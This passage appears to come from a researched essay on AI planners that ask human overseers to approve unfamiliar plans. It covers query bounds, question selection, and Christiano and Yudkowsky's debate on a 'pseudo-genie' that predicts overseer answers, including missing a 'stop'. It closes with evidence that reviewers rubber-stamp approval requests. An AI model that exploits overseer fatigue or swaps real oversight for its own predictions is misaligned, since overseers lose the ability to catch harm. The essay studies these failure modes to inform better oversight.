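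Using fewer features reduces the number of neighbourhoods, but it can break local generalization. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that records only size will put two very different cases close together. A better description would place them far apart, and the agent would then have to ask about both.

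### Rewards and moves that cannot be undone

The 2025 paper also extends the model to agents that try to avoid catastrophe and also collect as much reward as the mentor would. In this version, the agent's actions determine which situation it faces next, and some of them are irreversible.

In the simplest case, which the paper calls "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has to learn by trial can't tell them apart before it tries one, and it can't go back after a wrong choice, but a single query solves the problem.

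This change requires a different definition of regret. In the earlier model, regret compares the agent with a mentor placed in the same situations the agent met. By that standard, an agent stuck in Hell does as well as anyone could, because all actions there are equally bad. The new definition compares the agent with a mentor who acts separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, nearly the most it could have lost.

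Plaut and colleagues then show that avoiding catastrophe in every environment is enough to collect reward as well. If an algorithm keeps its total loss in the catastrophe model below R in every environment, its total reward in the new setting falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R. Since R goes to zero as jobs get longer, so does the average shortfall per step. An algorithm that avoids every possible kind of catastrophe has to stay close to the situations the mentor would have reached, so it collects similar rewards. An agent that merely stays safe in one environment will not necessarily do well there.

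The paper also improves the bound on queries, whose first factor becomes T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, with constants and other factors left out as before, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Features | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

With ten features, even the improved figure is more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, which they attribute to the number of queries needed to cover a space of many dimensions. They expect that giving the agent data at the start would help considerably. A conservative AI would start with its approved examples, but those cover only the cases near them, so a planner with 10,000 approved burrito plans would still have no example near its first plan for a nanomachine.

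They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because approximating the class of policies takes too much computation and the agent has to measure distances between situations perfectly. They liken the second requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built.

### Learners that may never be wrong

In Plaut and colleagues' models, some mistakes do little harm because the agent makes them on cases close to ones it has asked about. The "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework described earlier treats no mistake as minor, and its limit on queries has to hold even if an opponent chooses every case.

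Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, give general limits on the number of questions for two kinds of learner. A learner that memorises answers asks at most once for each possible case. A learner that keeps a list of possible rules and asks when they disagree needs at most one query fewer than the number of rules. Their example is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the troublemaker, is present and another, the peacemaker, is not. With 20 regulars, there are 1,048,576 possible groups of drinkers but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that memorises could therefore ask more than a million times before it can predict every evening, while one that knows the form of the rule asks at most 379 times.

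The number of questions can be small even when there are infinitely many possible rules. Suppose the learner has to predict the distance from any given place to a hidden point on a map. The first answer puts the point somewhere on a circle. A second answer, from a different place, usually leaves two candidates, and a third, from a place not in line with the first two, identifies the point. Three questions are enough to predict every distance because each answer rules out almost every point on the map.

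Noisy answers increase the number of queries, even when the learner has only one quantity to find, such as a biased coin's chance of heads. One query would be enough if the learner could see that chance directly, but if each query returns a single toss, Li and colleagues' formula requires 738 queries to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

For some quite simple classes, the number of queries grows exponentially. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it has certain features from a list of n, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs to make at most n + 1 of them to find out. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries, or about a million for 40 features.

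Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use an even simpler class, in which exactly one case differs from all the others. An example is a single harmful plan among all the combinations of 20 yes-or-no features. Until the learner finds that plan, any plan it hasn't seen could be the harmful one, so a learner that may make no mistakes has to ask about each new plan, up to 1,048,575 times. If it may make one mistake, it never has to ask. It can call every plan safe until it is wrong, and then it knows which plan is harmful.

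Sayedi and colleagues work out this trade-off for any finite list of rules. Suppose there are a million rules and the learner may make one mistake. It goes with the majority of the remaining rules when fewer than 1,000 disagree, and asks otherwise. Each query then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so it can ask at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, and the learner avoids another by asking whenever those rules disagree. The total is at most about 2,000 queries, which a refinement reduces to about 1,400, compared with 999,999 if the learner may never be wrong. The limit falls to 300 if it may make two mistakes and to 60 if it may make five.

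Allowing one mistake in exchange for almost a million fewer questions is an excellent trade for most software. For a conservative AI, it depends on the mistake. If the mistake would be a bland burrito, the learner can skip those questions. If it might be a burrito containing botulinum toxin, the learner has to ask them all, unless people know something about poisons that shortens the list of possible rules.

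### New cases that differ from the old ones

A planner that learned from approved plans and now proposes different ones is subject to distribution shift, meaning that the cases it encounters in use come from a different distribution than those it learned from. Here too, a learner can avoid errors by abstaining, and each abstention corresponds to a query.

One policy is to abstain wherever the rules that fit the old cases disagree. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), point out that this can mean abstaining on every new case, even if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. An AI that sends a query each time it abstains could therefore send a very large number of queries even when its plans are not novel.

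*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with an algorithm that examines a whole batch of new cases before it classifies any of them. It trains a classifier on the old cases, then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the old cases but differs on many of the new ones. It abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a system on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. The version that separates new cases from old without using their labels was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of the ordinary letters it rejected were capitals.

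Their guarantee limits the sum of two rates, the rate of mistakes on new cases and the rate of abstention on cases like the old ones. Ignoring log factors, the limit is of the order of √(d/m), where m is the number of labelled old cases. This is 1% if d is 10 and m is 100,000. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that abstentions on new cases can't have a comparable limit, because a learner should sometimes reject most of those cases. The abstention rate on new cases is only guaranteed to be at most the rate on old ones plus the distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.3, the learner in this example might abstain on up to 31% of new cases. At a distance of 1, the limit is above 100%, so the learner might abstain on all of them.

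Kalai and Kanade reach a similar conclusion by counting each abstention as a fixed loss. The learner's average loss is at most that fixed loss times the same distance, plus a term that shrinks as the number of old cases grows. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, an abstention counts as 0.1, and the distance is 0.1, the first term is 0.01. If old and new cases don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the first term is 0.1, the same as the average loss from asking about every case.

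Both methods have to see the new cases in advance. A planner could do this for a finished plan by submitting all its steps together, but not for steps it works out during the job. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, remove this requirement by letting the cases arrive one at a time. Ordinary cases come from a fixed distribution, and an opponent can insert any number of unfamiliar ones.

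In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) settle how well a learner can do in this setting if it doesn't know the ordinary distribution and the opponent fixes the inserted cases beforehand. Over T cases, for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, it can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its abstentions on ordinary cases to the order of d × T^(1−α). For some classes, no learner can do better. With a million cases and a d of 1, that allows about 1,000 of each (α = 1/2), or about 32 mistakes and 32,000 abstentions (α = 1/4). A learner that knows the ordinary distribution does far better, making at most 48 mistakes and, on average, no more than two abstentions on ordinary cases.

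These totals exclude abstentions on unfamiliar cases, because the model assigns them no penalty. That makes sense for a spam filter, whose owner doesn't mind if it declines to classify a strange message. But a conservative planner's unfamiliar cases are its novel plans, and each abstention on one takes up the overseer's time. The most precise results on abstention therefore leave out most of the queries the overseer would have to answer when the plans are new.

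### What a count for a real planner would need

No theorem gives the number of queries a realistic planner would send. Nobody has built a conservative planner of the kind Yudkowsky described, so nobody has measured how many features it would use, how varied its overseer's possible policies would be, or how fast it would move into new territory. Most of the bounds also describe the worst case, and a planner working on ordinary problems could ask far less often.

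Plaut and colleagues' theorems also assume that a query covers one action at one step, which may not match how people would use such a system. An overseer might instead approve a whole plan at once, or a type of step wherever it occurs. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, of which 50 are unlike anything approved before, and those 50 belong to five types. The planner asks five times if one answer settles each type, and 50 times if every step needs its own answer. If the overseer rejects a step and the replacement plan contains 50 new steps of its own, the planner may have to ask 50 more times.

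The difference grows with later plans. If the next 100 plans use the same five types of step, a planner that can generalise from its first five answers asks no more questions. If each plan introduces five new types, it asks about 500 more. If every unfamiliar step needs its own answer, it asks about 5,000 more.

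## Asking fewer questions by selecting them and predicting answers

A planner can ask its overseer fewer questions by choosing the ones whose answers would resolve the most uncertainty. It can avoid far more questions by predicting the overseer's answers and acting on those predictions. Researchers have built and tested several ways of selecting questions, but the case for prediction on the scale a conservative AI might need rests mainly on a debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

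### Asking about parts of a plan

Plans often share side effects, so an answer about one side effect can settle many plans, whereas an answer about a whole plan settles only that plan. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) applies this to a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through doors the robot would have to open and past boxes it can move or walk around. The user hasn't said anything about the carpet, the three boxes or the three doors, so the robot treats all seven as off limits until it has permission to change them.

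To find out which of them are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change anything. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the robot lists the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so the robot adds both to the list. It keeps replanning with different combinations of listed items ruled out, until no new items appear. The final list is the carpet, one door and two boxes. The robot never needs to ask about the third box or the other two doors, because its best plan would leave them alone whatever the user said about the rest.

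An answer can also make other questions unnecessary. If the user forbids the robot from opening the door, it doesn't need to ask about the boxes. If the user allows it to open the door, the robot can reach the switch by walking around the boxes, and further questions would only help it get there sooner.

Zhang and colleagues also consider a user who will put up with one interruption, covering at most k items. For each possible set of k items, the robot finds the case in which asking about a different set would have improved its plan the most. That improvement is the set's worst-case regret, and the robot asks about the set for which it is smallest. Zhang and colleagues tested this method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly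 all of them, every method found good questions.

The robot in that work already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that starts without a safe plan. The robot asks about one item at a time and tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

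Suppose the robot has only two plans. Both dirty a carpet, but the first also moves a box and the second also opens a door. The robot thinks the user is 50% likely to allow a dirty carpet and 60% likely to allow each of the other changes. If it asks about the carpet first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, and it finishes after one question half the time because a refusal rules out both plans. If it instead takes the plan most likely to be acceptable and starts with the change in it that the user is most likely to allow, it needs 2.24 on average.

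The best order changes when the user is likely to refuse. If the chance of permission is 90% for the carpet and 10% for each of the others, the robot should ask about the box and then the door, because neither plan is acceptable if the user refuses both. This takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if it starts with the carpet. A planner that proposes unfamiliar methods to a wary overseer would often be in this position, and would save the most time by finding out early that the overseer won't accept any of its plans.

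In either design, a badly chosen question leaves the robot with a slower plan or makes it ask more questions than it needed to, but the robot still changes nothing without permission. This protection depends on the list of things a plan might change, and on the robot's ability to predict which of them each plan will change. Someone can write a fairly complete list for an office, but nobody knows what the list should contain for a plan that uses a new kind of nanomachine.

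Both papers also assume that the robot learns nothing about other items from an answer about one, so permission to dirty one carpet doesn't extend to the next. In a building with a hundred similar carpets, the robot would ask many needless questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping items that the user is certain to treat alike and asking about one of them. This reduces the number of questions in the same way as letting one answer settle a whole type of step, but the robot has to know which items belong together.

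Sometimes the planner does better to ask for a fact than for a decision. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give a simple example with a hospital analogy. Two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct for a case. A computer knows only the first, which might come from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor knows only the second, which might come from the patient's own account. Each alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing which of them decides can do better. If the doctor tells the computer the second fact, the computer is right every time.

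Pugnana and colleagues then limit the share of cases in which the computer may ask. If the limit is 10%, for example, the best policy is to ask in the tenth of cases where the answer is expected to improve the result most. This is the value-of-information test described earlier, with a limit on the share of cases in place of a penalty for each question.

### Deciding how often to ask

In another approach, the user sets how often the AI may fail, and this determines how often it has to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, which does this for robots that plan with a language model. The model suggests four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the robot discards all options below a cut-off. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise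 it asks a person to choose.

KnowNo sets the cut-off using 400 example scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. If the user will accept failure in 15% of tasks, the correct option must pass the cut-off in at least 85% of the examples, plus a small margin for chance variation in the sample. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, if the model gives five options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04, the robot asks about the first two. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets the cut-off using the lowest probability that the correct option received at any step, so the failure target applies to the whole task.

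This technique, conformal prediction, works even if the model's probabilities are poor. A model that often gives the correct option a low probability gets a lower cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen task, without running the physical robot, the rate of asking rose from 67% to 86% and the system still met its target.

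They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a fixed total. They set both methods to produce correct plans equally often, then ran them on real robots:

| Task | Method | How often it asked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | KnowNo | 58% of steps | 74% |
| Sorting food, several steps | Simpler method | 72% of steps | 72% |
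| Sorting food, several steps | Never asks | 0% | 38% |
| Kitchen jobs, one step | KnowNo | 67% of jobs | 76% |
| Kitchen jobs, one step | Simpler method | 81% of jobs | 75% |
| Kitchen jobs, one step | Never asks | 0% | 51% |

KnowNo reduced the rate of asking by 14 percentage points in both tasks. That is useful, but a person still had to be on hand almost all the time, because the robot asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot might ask fewer questions in an ordinary kitchen.

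The targets in these tests allowed incorrect plans in 25% and 15% of cases. A conservative AI would need a much stricter target, which requires many more examples. Ren and colleagues want to be 99% sure that their examples aren't misleading. By their formula, a 99.9% success rate at that confidence would require at least 4,603 labelled scenarios. With fewer, no cut-off is low enough and the robot has to ask every time. Labelling 400 scenarios with several steps took them about four hours, so labelling 4,603 would take about 46. That is practical for sorting food, but less so if each scenario is a research plan that an expert needs a day to assess.

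The guarantee also applies only on average, to new scenarios that come from the same distribution as the examples. If 1% of a robot's jobs involve novel plans, the robot could fail at all of them and still meet a 99% target. If novel plans become more common than they were among the examples, the guarantee no longer holds. It also assumes that the person always answers faithfully.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, a 2026 paper by Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, does not assume that new cases resemble old ones. It measures failure by missed support, which is the share of cases where the agent acted alone, out of all those where help would have improved its output. The user chooses an acceptable share, say 10%, and the algorithm adjusts how readily the agent asks for help.

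The agent gives each case a score, which estimates how likely help is to improve the result. If the score reaches a threshold, it asks. If not, it still asks with a small fixed probability, because it can only find out that it should have asked by asking. The threshold then moves according to what the agent learns:

- If help makes no difference, the threshold stays where it is.
- If help improves a case above the threshold, the threshold rises slightly, and the agent will ask a little less.
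- If help improves a case below the threshold, the threshold drops sharply, since each random check stands in for many cases that the agent didn't check.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of missed cases stays within a margin of error of the target whatever order the cases come in, but the margin shrinks slowly. If the agent randomly checks 5% of the cases below its threshold, the largest term in the margin, at 95% confidence, is about 26 percentage points after 10,000 cases in which help would have been useful. It falls to 2.6 points after a million such cases.

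They tested the method with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. Each model first decided when to seek help, and the algorithm then aimed for the same rate of missed support with fewer requests. When it learned its scores from the text of the task, it needed less help in all 12 combinations of model and task. Scores based only on the model's stated confidence were unreliable, and in some combinations they led to many more requests than the model had made on its own. Models also judged poorly when to ask in Scale AI's benchmark, described earlier.

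The help in these experiments came from datasets, a database tool or a stronger model, so the results don't show how the method would work with a human overseer. The measure also counts every missed case equally, however much harm it does. For a conservative AI, the random checks may come too late, because the threshold drops only after a check reveals a problem, and by then the agent may already have acted alone on several cases of the same kind.

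### Questions that are hard to answer

A question can seem very informative by a robot's calculations but be impossible for anyone to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens with a popular method called volume removal. The method picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most remaining possibilities. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, and it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be right. The method divides the range in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the answer is useless because the user can't tell those speeds apart.

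Bıyık and colleagues prove that the method also gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options, although the answer reveals nothing. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a different one.

They propose to score questions by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's uncertainty when answering.

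The second term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the robot knew the user's preferences exactly. If two options are identical, the robot can't predict the answer, but the user is also choosing at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the options are two very different speeds, and the user will clearly prefer one but the robot doesn't know which, the gain is 1 bit. In simulations, the robot learned faster with this score. Users found its questions easier, both in simulation and with a real robot. With the same approach, the robot can also stop asking once the expected gain no longer justifies the user's time.

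The second term depends on the robot's model of how people choose. If that model wrongly predicts that the overseer will understand a choice between two nanomachines, the planner will give that question the top score. People may also be able to answer a question without seeing its point. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) reports that people watching a robot often find its informative questions arbitrary and misleading.

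### Replacing questions with predictions

The simplest prediction is that the overseer would give the same answer as last time. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes this prediction from a written memory of the user's preferences. If an instruction is ambiguous and the memory contains nothing relevant, the agent asks and stores the reply. Once a user has told it that their favourite drink is Coke, it won't ask them again.

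If that person now prefers Sprite, the agent will fetch Coke without asking, because it detects no uncertainty. Liang and colleagues call this "confidently wrong". They show that asking questions before acting can't solve the problem, since the agent has no reason to ask. An agent that accepts corrections afterwards can keep its mistakes to about one per change of preference. That is acceptable for drinks, but not when a mistake is irreversible.

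Christiano wanted to use prediction much more widely. In the discussion of task AI on Arbital, he objected that a genie, Bostrom's name for an AI that carries out orders, needs human involvement in every medium-term or long-term decision, which he thought would soon become impractical. People may need advice from AI systems to make these decisions, and those systems also need people to make decisions for them. He argued that the human effort could therefore grow exponentially, which would be far worse than a hundredfold increase.

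Suppose an overseer consults an AI about one difficult decision, and that AI's work involves five decisions of its own. If each of those needs advice from another AI with five more decisions to make, and so on, there are 625 decisions four levels down and 781 altogether. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906. The effort grows this way only if the later decisions are nearly as hard as the original one. If people can make most of them without help, the chain ends after a level or two. Christiano didn't estimate how often that would happen.

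His alternative was what he called a pseudo-genie, a modified version of any genie that behaves safely with human involvement. Whenever the original genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the human's response and continues as if the human had given it. With a probability of 1%, a job that would have produced 5,000 queries produces about 50.

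Christiano made two claims about this design:

- The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too.
- The strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the original genie would have failed too.

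The weak claim is nearly true by definition, because a pseudo-genie that always predicts correctly behaves just like the genie. The strong claim, which implies that small errors about what people want are survivable, matters more in practice because no predictor is always right.

Christiano believed this because most prediction errors don't look malignant. An AI that slightly misjudges its user will do things the user doesn't quite want, but it would have to misjudge the user wildly to predict an instruction that it can see will lead to the user's death. He thought losing control of one's machines was no subtler than dying, so a predictor good enough to avoid causing the user's death should also be able to avoid causing a loss of control. He set aside the problem that an AI might come to believe it is in a simulation where something hostile is about to replace the human, and predict bizarre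 answers for that reason.

### Where Yudkowsky thought prediction would fail

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, but listed things that would have to go right. One was that people would have to answer the same way whether or not they had seen the earlier questions. An overseer who has answered 99 queries knows the background to the hundredth. If the pseudo-genie predicted the first 99 answers instead, the overseer lacks that background and may answer the hundredth differently. The pseudo-genie therefore has to predict how an overseer who had followed the whole job would answer, but it can check its predictions only against the answers of one who hasn't.

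His main objection was that the predictions may fail at the most critical points. He expected most of the genies people would want to build to be unable to predict human answers reliably there, or at least that nobody could know their predictions were reliable. He agreed that if a genie could predict the answers reliably, turning it into a pseudo-genie would probably take much less work than building it had.

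He illustrated the problem with ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", which the human sees as an absurd mistake. The prediction was sensible given what the AI had to go on, because a standard formula for estimating a probability from repeated observations gives a 10 in 11 chance of red after nine reds in a row.

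The barrel example targets the strong claim. What seems obviously wrong to a human may be entirely reasonable given the AI's data, so the AI can't use obviousness as a warning sign. The contents of the barrels stand for the parts of human values that past answers don't fully determine. Pugnana and colleagues' example has a similar gap, since the computer cannot get beyond 50% without a fact that only the doctor knows. But that computer can identify the missing fact and ask for it, while the AI with the barrels has no sign that the tenth barrel is different.

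Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a human would make in at least one out of 100 rounds of instructions. In any single round the human most likely won't make it, so a pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely response never predicts the remark. If the chance is 1% in each round, independently of the others, a real human has a 63% chance of making the remark within 100 rounds and a 99% chance within 500. Consulting the human occasionally does little to help, because a pseudo-genie that does so in 1% of rounds will hear the remark only about once in 10,000 rounds.

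Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that, after 99 rounds of silence, a good predictor would give the remark a very high probability in the hundredth. He accepted that omitting it then would be a prediction error, but thought a system with only partial knowledge of people might well make that error. The decline may also be gradual, spread over a million predicted rounds, with no final round.

A pseudo-genie could partly fix this by drawing its predicted answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities. The remark would then turn up about as often as it should, but it might not turn up at the right time, which matters if the remark is "stop".

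Safeguards made of several weak checks have the same problem. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a human has ten opportunities to notice that something is wrong. If the human has a 30% chance of noticing each time, a miss is always the most likely result, so the pseudo-genie predicts ten misses. But a real human would notice at least once 97% of the time if the checks were independent. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely because he expected someone who misses one check to be prone to miss the others, in which case the original genie would also be unsafe.

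By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted that a pseudo-genie with accurate enough predictions would be about as safe as the genie it came from, though Yudkowsky added that the predictions must turn out correct, not just be reasonable given past data. Both thought that early systems would need people for abilities the AI lacked. They disagreed about how well the systems worth building would predict people, and about how much damage moderate errors would do. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a space shuttle, which one faulty seal can destroy. Christiano thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

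Neither of them had any measurements, and their exchange took place before language models could predict human answers to a wide range of questions. Current models make the general idea of a pseudo-genie more believable, but it is still unclear whether predictions would be accurate at the critical junctures, which are rare and unlike the ordinary cases on which people can test a model.

### Predicted answers about novel plans

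A conservative planner asks about plans that are unlike the approved ones, so predictions have to replace human answers for the kinds of plans where it has the fewest answers to learn from.

In the last section's example, 100 plans contained 5,000 unfamiliar steps, ten of each of 500 types. A pseudo-genie that consults its overseer 1% of the time asks about 50 steps. The chance that it asks about at least one of the ten steps of a particular type is a little under 10%, so the overseer sees about 48 of the 500 types. The pseudo-genie avoids 99% of the questions, mostly by guessing what the overseer would think of types of step the overseer has never considered.

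A safer version would always ask about the first step of each type and use prediction only for the rest. With random checks on 1% of the remaining 4,500 steps, it would ask roughly 545 questions. Nearly all the saving would then come from steps that repeat an earlier type. The pseudo-genie would also have to recognise new types. But the tenth barrel looks just like the other nine to the AI, so this version would also predict "red".

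Christiano acknowledged a related difficulty with a more ambitious proposal, described in Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*. The AI would choose each action by predicting what its user would decide after considering the situation at great length, which might mean years of study or the development of new branches of science. Nobody can carry out this deliberation, so nobody can give the AI examples of its results. The AI would have to learn from easier questions and apply what it learned to harder ones, and Christiano conceded that this may not work. If it failed, he expected the AI to be useless but harmless.

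Asking a real person is better than predicting their answer only if they would contribute something the prediction lacks. Suppose a planner proposes a nanomachine without realising that it will poison people. The planner will predict approval, and the prediction may be correct, because the overseer doesn't realise it either. A real query would take up the overseer's time without preventing any harm. If the planner knows about the poison and describes it, predicting a refusal is easy, and Christiano's confidence seems justified.

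Prediction is worse than asking in the cases between these two, where the overseer would notice something the planner missed or object to a consequence that no past answer covers. Those cases are the main reason to have an overseer. How common they are among novel plans depends on how much of those plans people understand when asked to approve them.

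## How the number of questions affects the quality of answers

An overseer who understands a harmful plan can still approve it by mistake, and this is more likely when nearly all the other plans are harmless. This is normal with a conservative planner, because it asks about unfamiliar plans and most of those do no harm. The overseer may approve a hundred plans before seeing one they should reject. A more cautious rule for when to ask adds mostly harmless plans, so harmful ones become an even smaller share of what the overseer reviews.

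Harmful plans can be missed simply because they are rare, since people often miss rare things even when they are rested and trying. Fatigue is a separate problem, because answering many requests in a row would lower the quality of the answers even if half the plans were harmful. Habit is a third problem, because someone who has approved every request so far may approve the next one without reading it. The three usually occur together, but rest relieves fatigue without making harmful plans any less rare.

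A mistaken approval can also do damage later, because the harmful plan becomes one of the planner's approved examples.

### Rarity

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much more quickly that there was no tool when tools were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

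Detection can fall much further when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Boredom may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. The group with few targets missed a larger share of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for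 most of the difference. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because their statistical models were hard to tell apart and two decades of earlier work suggest that it does.

These tasks resemble plan review in that nearly every case is negative. But the searchers know exactly what they are looking for, and it is in plain view. An overseer doesn't know what form the harm would take, which should make detection worse. The overseer can, however, spend hours on a plan and ask for more detail, which should make detection better. The search experiments don't show which difference matters more.

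### Fatigue and habit in medicine

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a paper about when a machine should hand cases to a tired expert, draws on data about fatigue in radiologists reading mammograms. Over 100 continuous readings, their recall (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 78% to 66%. Cancers presumably stayed about equally rare throughout, so rarity doesn't explain the decline.

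The best-known example of habit is how clinicians respond to drug alerts, which hospital software shows when a new prescription may interact badly with another drug. Across 34 studies from Asia, Europe and the United States, clinicians overrode between 55% and 98% of these alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how, after enough false alarms, clinicians override alerts automatically and overlook the ones that could prevent harm.

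An override is not always a mistake, though. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in most overrides, the doctor said they were acting on the warning while going ahead with the prescription. The override rate alone doesn't show how many dangers doctors missed, and Ray and Wilson (2026) point out that researchers have no clear criteria for when alert fatigue is present.

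Like queries from a conservative AI, drug alerts interrupt busy professionals and come from software that errs on the side of asking. But a doctor often knows the drugs and the patient better than the software does, and may have seen the same alert many times, so a quick override can be well informed. An overseer who is asked about a novel plan, by contrast, hasn't seen it before.

### Approval of coding agents' requests

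The closest existing case is an AI agent that asks permission to act. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because if 1% of the commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

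Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

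The decline could be due to fatigue, habit, or a growing belief that nothing dangerous would turn up, and the experiment can't separate these. But testers who saw the dangerous command early still missed it 83% of the time, so most of the failure was there from the start. The testers worked in a special environment with no code of their own to lose, so people protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic filter.

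Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging for an AI that asks about whole plans, but users may be rejecting plans they find clumsy or off target, and the figure doesn't show how many harmful plans they would catch. The two kinds of request also differ in how much information they contain. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, finds that most approval requests are a single line containing a raw command.

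Some people who get too many approval requests turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, which the paper attributes to sessions with hundreds of requests. In 31 reports, a request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

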